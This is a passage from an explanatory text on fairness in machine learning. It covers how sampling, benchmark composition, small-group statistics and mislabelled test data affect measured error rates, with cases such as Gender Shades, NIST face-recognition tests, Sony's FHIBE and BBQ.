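Rafferty and Rajan conclude that models consistently do worse on under-represented groups. The age results partly support them, because the smallest age group had the lowest AUC in every collection. But the models did worse on women than on men even in PadChest, where women were the majority, and much worse on PadChest's patients aged 65 and over than on a middle-aged group half the size. Older patients' X-rays may be harder to classify, for example because these patients often have several conditions at once. The researchers trained each model only once, so some smaller differences could be due to chance.

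### How many people to sample from each group

Developers who can collect new data need to know how to divide a limited budget between groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for group g as

error ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own records can reduce. Records from anyone reduce the second, and δ is the error that remains however much data the developers collect. In this model, removing a group does little harm if σ is small, because other people's records can take its place.

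The sample with the lowest average error gives a group a share proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as everyone else, its best share of the sample is 25% when p = 1. When p = 0.5, which is close to the values the researchers estimated for one set of images, its best share is 19%. A developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore still over-sample the group, because each extra record helps a small group more than a large one. The calculation assumes that p is the same for every group, which was often untrue in the experiments.

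Rolf and colleagues varied groups' shares of the training data on five datasets. Average error usually changed little over a wide middle range of shares but could rise sharply at the extremes. With skin images, it rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training set. Errors for individual groups varied much more than the average, so developers could often reduce one group's error without making the model worse overall.

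For women in Adult, the fitted value of p was 0.018, so having ten times as many women would shrink the first term by about 4%. This fits Ceccon's finding of a small effect until the last women were removed. Rolf's team had removed the features that directly revealed sex, which probably made men's records more useful for predicting women's incomes. The fitted values were unstable, though, and the team warns against relying on the exact numbers.

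Giving more weight to the records of a small group is cheaper than collecting new ones. It helped most on the image datasets when one group was very scarce, though a better sample would have helped more. It had little effect on the Adult dataset and made predictions worse on a book review dataset.

Rolf's team also tried using a small pilot sample to plan a larger one. They took 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the error model, and chose the mix that should give the lowest error for whichever genre did worse. On average, this mix did better than equal numbers or the population's proportions. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the share recommended for the same genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten different pilots.

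AEquity, a tool for health data presented in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), uses a pilot sample to guide further data collection. In a test on chest X-rays, the pilot included 512 Black and 512 white patients, about 3% of the available data. For each diagnosis, the developers scored how easily a model could learn from each group's images and from both groups' images combined. They used the scores to decide whether to add equal numbers of images from both groups or concentrate on one, up to a total of 30,000 images.

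Choosing between two plans requires less precision than calculating an exact share, so AEquity may be less affected by the instability that Rolf found. But AEquity's final sample is almost 30 times the size of its pilot, and Rolf's recommendations were unreliable when the final sample was only eight times the size of the pilot. A hospital using either method should draw several pilots and check that they lead to the same choice before it pays for thousands of new images.

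## Benchmarks that leave people out

A good average score can hide a model's failures on a small group, such as pregnant patients in a medical dataset. The smaller the group's share of the test set, the less those failures lower the average.

### How an average hides a group

A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates for the different groups, weighted by each group's share of the test set. If a group makes up a share w of the test, its error rate is e₁, and everyone else's is e₂, then

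overall error = w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂.

Suppose Model A is wrong about 34.7% of the people in one group and 0.8% of everyone else. If the group makes up 4.4% of the test, the overall error is 0.044 × 34.7% + 0.956 × 0.8%, or 2.3%. If the group makes up a quarter of the test, the same model has an overall error of 9.3%.

The group's share can also change which model looks best. Suppose Model B is wrong about 10% of the group and 2% of everyone else.

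| Group's share of the test | Model A's overall error | Model B's overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Model A scores higher overall whenever the group makes up less than about 4.6% of the test. A developer who relied on the first row would gain a tenth of a percentage point overall but choose the model that fails the group more than three times as often.

If the group is also 4.4% of the use population, 2.3% is a correct estimate of how often Model A will be wrong overall, but it doesn't measure how often the model will be wrong for members of the group. If the group is a quarter of the use population, the overall estimate is also wrong, because the true error rate is four times as high.

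### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of this problem, tested commercial programs that classify a person in a photograph as male or female. The numbers for Model A come from this study, although the two error rates belong to different companies' products.

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs, was long the standard test for face recognition. Researchers estimated that it was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One company's system reached 97.35% accuracy on it, but nobody reported the system's accuracy separately by race or gender.

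Many such collections also left out any face that a face detector missed, because their creators used one to choose the pictures. The US government's IJB-A benchmark, released in 2015, avoided detectors and was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, was a benchmark specifically for classifying gender and age.

Neither benchmark recorded skin colour, so one of the researchers labelled a picture of each person using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. The researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker" and the rest as "lighter". They then built a new benchmark, which is shown in the last row of the table.

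| Benchmark | People | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In IJB-A, 4.4% comes to just 22 darker-skinned women.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark consists of official photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations have either mostly dark or mostly light skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The researchers labeled gender based on names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products offered only two.

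In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Scoring by sex alone or skin colour alone would have understated their error rate. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

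The mix of people in the older benchmarks could hide much of this error. If IBM's error rate for each of the four groups stayed the same, its overall error on a test with IJB-A's mix would be 5.1%, less than half the 12.1% that the researchers measured.

Photo quality is an unlikely explanation for the errors. Pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors, because the software could have been relying on hairstyles or face shapes that were rare in its training data.

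The study shows that someone testing the products on IJB-A or Adience could easily have missed the problem. It can't show that a bad benchmark misled these three companies, because none of them had published scores on any existing benchmark or described their training data.

### The companies' new versions

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and the gap between each product's best and worst group had shrunk.

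| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

The companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points without raising those for lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original study had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7%, and darker-skinned women must have accounted for about three-quarters of its errors.

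The study does not prove that public criticism made the three companies act, as the computing magazine Communications of the ACM points out. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the paper probably had some influence.

A good result is also weaker evidence the second time a benchmark is used. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but anyone could download them from the parliaments' websites. A company could have tuned its product to these politicians without improving it as much for other people.

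IBM's own test shows that a flawed score can hide errors even when the people in the test are well chosen. The company copied the benchmark and reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women, but it counted only cases where its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. A customer who needs an answer for every photograph would get the higher error rate.

### What NIST's face-recognition tests find now

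Face recognition software, unlike software that classifies gender, compares two photographs and calculates how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold, it treats them as photos of the same person. It can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photos of one person (a false negative). In 2019, NIST reported that most of the algorithms it tested were less accurate for some groups than for others.

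The best algorithms are now extremely accurate on average. In a June 2026 talk, Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, said that a leading algorithm will always find a person in a database if the photographs are good enough and not too far apart in time (Grother 2026, *Face Recognition*). The exceptions he listed included twins and demographic differences.

Those differences are mostly in false positives. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), false positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though not with every algorithm. Using the same threshold for everyone, one algorithm falsely matched pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

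These rates matter more when the software searches a whole database. NIST gives a simplified example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never confuses a woman with a man. If police search for a woman who isn't in the database, the chance that the software returns someone else is about 18%. For a man it is 0.8%, even though the database has four times as many men.

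The make-up of a database can distort even a score reported for a single group. NIST's test database includes about 94,000 women from East Asia and 28,000 from Eastern Europe. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for the East Asian women. Their larger group gave them 3.4 times as many chances of a false match, so adjusting for group size would leave a difference of about 60 times. Another algorithm's rates never exceeded three times its rate for Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

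NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests two ways unrepresentative data can cause these gaps. First, a group's false positives can rise if developers had too few of its members in their training data. Second, developers recommend a threshold based on their own tests, and if those tests left out the people a customer will search for, the customer will get more false positives than expected. This evaluation bias has an immediate effect because the test results determine how the product behaves. NIST advises choosing a threshold strict enough for the group with the most false positives, although a stricter threshold also makes the software miss more true matches.

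Critics object that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that the large gaps in false positives appear even in good portraits. It accepts that poor lighting and camera angles increase false negatives, and that nobody has fully worked out how they affect false positives. This is a convincing defence of NIST's findings on those gaps, but a police force using blurred video still can't estimate its own error rate from a test on portraits.

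The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. Unequal error rates are only part of the explanation. Police often set their software to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and an officer has to reject them all to avoid a misidentification.

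### How Sony built a better benchmark

After *Gender Shades*, IBM tried to fix the shortage of diverse faces with a dataset of Flickr photos. The people in the photos had not agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who leads AI governance at Sony, calls this kind of situation a catch-22, since developers who wanted to test their models for bias had to use pictures that others had collected unethically.

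Her team's alternative is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony released in November 2025 alongside an article in *Nature*. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who came from 81 countries or regions (Nature Asia, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Sony hired companies to recruit the participants, who signed a consent form explaining that their pictures would be public and that someone might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. Participants received at least the local minimum wage for their time. Anyone who changes their mind can have their pictures removed and keep the money. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it, but it can't undo research that has already used the pictures.

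The participants reported their own age, ancestry, skin tone, hairstyle and pronouns, among other things, which avoids most of the guesswork about race and gender in earlier audits. Xiang's team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because people more often make their pronouns public. The participants also took the photographs in ordinary places with their own cameras, so the pictures vary much more than official portraits do. They recorded details such as the weather and lighting.

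These details can help explain an error as well as detect it. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* (2025) reports that some models were less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns, partly because their hairstyles varied more, a factor earlier researchers had overlooked. Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest explanations of this kind.

In a post titled *FHIBE*, Xiang's team also reported tests of models that connect pictures with language. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, sometimes got people's gender wrong because of their hairstyle. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, linked people of African ancestry with rural places and with crime more often than it did other people. Both models are several years old, so these results show what the benchmark can find but are little evidence about current products.

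### Who is still missing from FHIBE

Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag report that it didn't fully succeed. Young people and people with African or Asian ancestry are over-represented, and there are too few older people and people with lighter skin. Even with perfect balance, each group would have had only about 40 people, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a group's error rate.

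Sony excluded children from the benchmark because of the risks to their privacy and rights. It also excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington state. Every participant had to pass a short English test. People of Chinese ancestry living elsewhere could join, but the benchmark can't measure how well a model works on photographs taken by people in China, or on most of the world's non-English speakers in their own surroundings.

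Protecting the participants also limits what others can learn. Sony asked about disability and pregnancy but released only the totals, so an outside auditor can't calculate a model's error rate for disabled people. The terms of use forbid testing products meant for law enforcement and products that sort people by their physical features. These terms appear to rule out repeating the *Gender Shades* test, and they prevent auditors from using this benchmark for some of the products whose errors do the most harm.

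Collecting the photographs cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Legal work, quality checks and the technical platform cost another $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per photograph, not counting the salaries of the 25 Sony staff involved. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) says that the company had to hire its own inspectors because the suppliers' checks weren't good enough. A large company testing products used by millions of people can afford this, but it is a lot for a university team and would be far too expensive for a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures.

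### Dialects and small groups in tests of text

Benchmarks for text have the same problem. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors of AI-written text. It collected human writing from 41 groups, used language models to produce a matching version of each text, and scored each detector separately for each group.

One of the programs, Desklib, did well on school essays. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for White students and 0.93 for Black students. But on short informal texts, it scored 0.47 for standard American English, 0.33 for Singaporean English and 0.27 for African American English. On a benchmark of school essays alone, the program would have appeared to work equally well for Black and White writers. The dialect samples came from separate collections, though, so differences in length or subject could explain part of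 the gap.

The essays are also a real example of an average hiding a small group's result. Desklib's true positive rate was 86% for White students but 65% for American Indian and Alaska Native students, who wrote about 1% of the essays with a recorded race. The average for all students with a recorded race is about 84.8%, and leaving American Indian and Alaska Native students out of the test would raise it only to 85.0%.

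Equal scores can be misleading too. Another program, ZipPy, had F1 scores of 0.66 or 0.67 on all three dialects. But a program that put every text in the same category would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. ZipPy's scores were similar because it could barely distinguish human writing from AI writing in any of the dialects.

Basu and colleagues' results should be read with some caution because the paper is unclear about what the scores measure. They say they tested the programs only on human-written texts, but most of their figures would be impossible without AI-written texts as well. They also switch between treating human writing and AI writing as the "positive" result. The differences between groups are still informative, but they don't show how often each program would mistake a student's own writing for AI writing.

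### Whose knowledge do exam questions test?

Developers often compare language models on exam questions. One of the most widely used sets, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including American history, American foreign policy and law. Developers who wanted to test other languages often translated it, so a model tested in Swahili might still have to answer questions about the US constitution.

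For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked people to label a sample of 2,850 MMLU questions. They found that 28% required knowledge specific to a culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. They then released an improved version of the benchmark in 42 languages and marked the questions in that 28% so that developers can score them separately.

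Models' rankings changed when the researchers used only the culturally specific questions instead of the full set. The Model A and Model B example showed the same problem with people instead of questions. A developer in Kenya who picks the top model on the full test may be choosing it for knowledge of American law that their customers will never need. Separating the questions doesn't completely solve this, because the culturally specific ones are still mostly Western. Testing knowledge of Kenya requires new questions, preferably written by people who live there.

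Benchmarks for bias have the same limitation. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has more than 58,000 questions about nine kinds of stereotype, including age, disability, religion and race. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something bad. In one version, the text doesn't include the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. In the other, the text gives the answer, and the researchers check whether the model is less accurate when that answer contradicts a stereotype. The models they tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

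BBQ covers stereotypes that are common in the English-speaking United States, as its paper states. None of its nine categories is caste, for example, so a model could get a perfect score and still be prejudiced against Dalits. A translated version can also test for stereotypes that people in the other country don't hold.

When Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) made *KoBBQ*, a Korean version of the BBQ benchmark, they kept some of the original questions, changed the groups in others and removed those that made no sense in Korea. They also added new categories, such as region of origin within Korea, and surveyed Koreans to check that the stereotypes existed there. This takes far more work than translation, but without it a low bias score in Korean might only mean that the questions covered American prejudices instead of Korean ones.

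### Who are the raters?

For open-ended questions, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. The result depends on who the raters are, just as a test set's results depend on which people it includes. Suppose 60% of one group of raters and 30% of another prefer Model A to Model B. If the first group provides 80% of the ratings, Model A wins with 54%. If each group provides half, Model B wins with 55%.

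Developers rarely publish much about their raters. An exception is OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and 19 filled in a survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Most were under 35. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences to those who had. But both groups were hired through the same channels, so this doesn't show that retired people or teenagers would agree.

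Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the answers. Some models moved several places in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants from one part of the world. Participants also chose different topics, so some of these changes may reflect what people asked about rather than what they liked. Nearly all the conversations were in English, so even this group left out most of the world's potential users.

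Those models are now out of date, and the ranking of current ones could be more or less sensitive to the choice of raters. A company that knows who its raters are can check this easily by recalculating the ranking with different weights for each group. If the same model ranks first every time, the mix of raters matters little for choosing the top model.

### Should developers keep using imperfect benchmarks?

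A shared benchmark can be worth keeping even when it leaves people out, because it makes results comparable. Researchers could show that Microsoft's product had improved between 2017 and 2018 only because they used the same photographs both times. If every company designed its own test, each could choose one that made its product look good, and customers couldn't compare the products fairly.

Grother describes NIST's tests as free, independent and repeatable, and NIST keeps the photographs secret so that developers can't train on them. Companies keep submitting new versions, so researchers can follow progress over many years, including progress for particular groups. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between groups are shrinking in the newest age-estimation algorithms NIST has tested.

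These are arguments for keeping the test data the same, which developers can do without relying on a single average. They can report each group's score on the same photographs or questions, then combine these into an overall score weighted to match the population the system is used on. Old results remain comparable, and banks in Lagos and Helsinki can each calculate a score for their own customers.

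Reweighting works only if the benchmark has enough people from each group. FHIBE includes no children, so reweighting it can't produce an error rate for them. With IJB-A, reweighting would use results from 22 women to represent all darker-skinned women. It also can't make studio portraits resemble security video. In these cases, developers need new test data. They can add it as a separate part of the benchmark, so that the old score is still available for comparisons but is no longer the only one used to judge a system.

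## How far a score for one group can be trusted

Scoring each group separately can reveal failures that an average hides, but a group's score may be far from the truth if the group is small or its test labels are wrong. Even an accurate score can mislead, because some groups' cases are harder to predict than others'.

### What 30 people can show

Suppose a model makes no errors on the 30 pregnant patients in a test set. If its true error rate for pregnant patients is p, the chance of getting all 30 right is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is 9.5%, so a perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate that high. By the same calculation, a perfect score on the 22 darker-skinned women in the IJB-A face benchmark would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 13%.

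A bad score for a small group is just as uncertain as a good one. Three errors among 30 people give an error rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 26%. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) discuss language models that stand in for survey respondents. They warn that comparing such a model with 30 real people from a group can't support a strong claim "in either direction".

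*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that even the most extreme result can be inconclusive when a group has only a few people. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse all four members of a group by chance one time in 16. That is 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold, so the refusal rate alone could never establish discrimination against those four.

The number of records can also overstate the evidence. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed 4,282 speech clips that earlier researchers had used to test five companies' transcription software. Only 105 people had recorded the clips, and software that makes errors on one of a person's clips will probably make errors on their others. When the team treated every clip as independent, the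 combination of race and gender seemed to affect accuracy beyond the separate effects of each. The evidence for this disappeared when they used one average score per speaker.

### How many people a comparison needs

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists, and 80% is a common target. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to calculate the sample size this requires. For two equally large groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each is

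n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For error rates of 5% and 10%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 432.

A common variant, which pools the two groups when calculating the chance of a false alarm, gives 435 people in each group. Halving the gap, to 5% against 7.5%, raises the number to about 1,470. An auditor who would tolerate a gap of two points needs about 1,200 people in each group to show that a real gap of five points exceeds that limit, because the difference to detect is then only three points.

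Comparing true positive rates of 95% and 90% takes the same 435 people per group, but all of them must have the condition. If one patient in ten has it, the auditor has to test 4,350 patients in each group. Rates near 50% vary more by chance, so detecting a five-point gap there takes about 1,560 people with the condition per group. For the income-prediction model that Singh and colleagues use as an example, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

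Finding no significant gap doesn't show that the groups are equal. *KAISEN* points out that this result may mean there is no gap, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling an undetected gap "unresolved" and looking for other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

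Singh and colleagues suggest that companies auditing their own models could reverse the test, so that a model counts as unfair until the data show otherwise. A small sample makes the usual test easier to pass, so the reversed test seems a better default for a developer, who would then have a reason to collect more data.

A score also depends on which test questions are sampled. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of stereotypes, and a similar number from a version with pictures. From each set they drew five different subsets of half the questions and five of about an eighth. In all 18 comparisons, scores varied more between the smaller subsets. One model's accuracy on the picture questions had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the larger subsets and 2.9 points across the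 smaller ones.

### Comparing many groups

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will, on average, raise an alarm in one of every 20 groups that have no gap. Across 20 such groups, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Across the 40 groups formed by combining two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands, the chance is 87%.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if no real gap existed. With m groups and a target of 5%, the limit for the group in position i is 5% × i/m. The auditor finds the last group whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that group and every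 group ranked before it.

Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented audit of ten groups.

| Position | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | No |

The second group is over its own limit, but the auditor still flags it because the third is within its limit. The auditor would flag all five groups without a correction, and only the first with a Bonferroni correction.

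Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps easier to miss. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with 20 outcomes, three of which had real effects. Each test had 81% power on its own, so uncorrected testing would find 2.4 of the three on average, but testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction found only 1.5. An auditor who plans to compare many groups therefore needs more people in each.

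Auditing methods published in 2026, including *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, use this procedure to flag groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, applied the same kind of control to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants. They checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for false positive rates more than five points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. To certify that a model works well, they require their bounds to hold for every group at once. This standard is stricter because wrongly declaring a model fair does more harm than a false flag.

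No formula can correct for comparisons that an auditor made but didn't report. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that choosing the score, the cut-off or the group after seeing the results makes the effective number of tests much larger than the number reported. It advises committing to these choices in advance and publishing every result, including unfavourable ones.

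### Searching for groups nobody named in advance

A model may be inaccurate for a group that no one thought to check. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, looked for such groups by testing two standard image models that they had trained to classify faces as male or female. They combined demographic attributes, such as race and age, with conditions such as lighting, image quality and accessories. They then ranked every combination above a minimum size by the models' accuracy on it.

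On UTKFace, a public collection of faces, one model was 92.3% accurate overall. Its accuracy fell to 86.6% in bright lighting, the worst single condition, and to 65.9% for the worst combination of conditions, so checking lighting alone would have missed most of this failure.

The paper doesn't report how many faces each group had. The score of 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, so the group may have had only 44 faces. If the search had covered 200 groups of that size, and the model's true accuracy was 92.3% for every group, there would still be a two-in-three chance that the worst group scored below 80%. But under the same assumption, a score as low as 29 out of 44 would occur less than once in a million groups, so the model probably is less accurate for this group, though the score may exaggerate the difference.

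Auditors can avoid this exaggeration by splitting the test data in two, searching for failing groups in one half, and reporting those groups' scores on the other half.

Aslam and colleagues also tried to repair the models and then repeated the search. One method, which gives the worst-performing groups more weight in training, cut the gap on UTKFace from 26.4 to 16.7 points. Nearly a third of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy, from 92.3% to 89.4%. Another method raised the lowest group score to 74.19%. That score matches 23 correct out of 31 but no whole number out of the original worst group's 44, so it probably belongs to a different group. An auditor should report both the new lowest score and the repaired model's score for the group that originally did worst.

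### When two biases simply add up

Many audits treat a combination of attributes as mattering in itself if the combined group's gap is larger than the gap for either attribute alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule is unreliable. Suppose a language model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. A Muslim woman is then √(3² + 4²), or 5, points away from a Hindu man. This gap is larger than the gap for either attribute alone, even though it is only the sum of two separate biases.

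The researchers built 150 artificial datasets in which attributes never interacted, and tested 738 pairs of attribute values in each. The usual rule wrongly flagged 66 pairs per dataset on average. Their alternative rule adds up the separate effects of the attributes and flags a pair only if its combined effect differs significantly from that sum. This rule wrongly flagged 0.09 pairs per dataset on average, but made more errors when the researchers rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale.

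Thirteen open language models answered questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people. The alternative rule flagged 3.0% of pairs on average, compared with 7.1% for the usual rule. Pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation showed the largest interaction in every model.

The usual rule's 66 flags were false alarms about interaction, but they may still reflect unequal treatment. The model in the example does rate the Muslim woman differently on both scales. An auditor who wants to know whom a model harms should look at the total gap. The test for interaction is more useful for choosing a repair, because in this example removing the separate biases against women and Muslims would also remove the bias against the Muslim woman.

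### Borrowing information from larger groups

Some groups are too small to score separately. Herlihy's team sampled 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. The sample included 620 women over 80, only 6 of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 people.

One solution is to move each group's score towards the average, with the largest adjustments for the smallest groups. In a method called *empirical Bayes*,

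estimate = average + w × (group's own score − average),

where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n). Here τ² measures how much the true scores vary between groups, and σ²/n measures how much a score for n people varies by chance.

Suppose a model misses 20% of ill patients on average, and the true miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 points between groups. In one group, it misses three of the six ill patients. The weight w on that group's own rate is then 0.27, and the group's estimated miss rate is 28% rather than the observed 50%. If the model had missed 50 of 100 ill patients in the group, w would be 0.86 and the estimate would be 46%.

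Herlihy and colleagues' own method uses regression to predict each group's score from its race, age and gender, and from other information such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty shrinks effects that the data don't clearly support. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

The researchers tested these methods by treating the full set of 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drawing 20 samples from it. Empirical Bayes and the regression were much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower without making them less reliable.

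These methods assume that a small group probably resembles the others. If the model misses half of the ill patients in the group of six, the estimate of 28% hides most of the problem. In the speech data, the regression pulled the scores of Black men, who had the highest error rates, and white women, who had the lowest, towards the average. This reduces the typical error across many groups, but an auditor looking for the one group that a model fails could miss it. Publishing the raw counts alongside the adjusted estimates is therefore safer.

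### When the test labels are wrong

Testing a model on more people won't correct its score if the labels are wrong. Suppose 100 women in a test set are ill, but doctors have diagnosed only 80 of them, and the model finds exactly those 80. Its measured true positive rate for women is 100% (80/80), but its real rate is 80% (80/100). If doctors have diagnosed all 100 ill men and the model finds 90, its rate for men is 90%, so it appears to work better for women when it works worse.

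Wrong labels can also make a better model score worse. If a new version also found ten of the undiagnosed women, its measured true positive rate would stay at 100% and the ten would count as false positives.

Faulty instruments can cause the same problem. *KAISEN* cites a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Among Black patients, it was three times as common for the device to show an acceptable level while a blood sample showed a dangerously low one. A test that took its labels from the device would wrongly record more Black patients as safe.

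*Independent relabelling* can estimate how many cases the records missed. The new assessors must examine people recorded as healthy, because rechecking only the 80 diagnosed women can't reveal the 20 who were missed. Suppose the test set has 1,000 women, 920 of them undiagnosed. Specialists who don't know the model's predictions examine a random 230 of the 920 and find five who are ill, none of whom the model had flagged. Scaling up to all 920 gives an estimated 20 missed cases and a true positive rate of 80%. But with only five cases found, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 90%.

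*Follow-up outcomes* are another source of better labels. If 12 of the undiagnosed women are diagnosed over the next year, and they were already ill at the time of the test, the model's true positive rate was at most 80/92, or 87%. But some of them may have fallen ill after the test, and doctors who missed a woman's illness once may miss it again.

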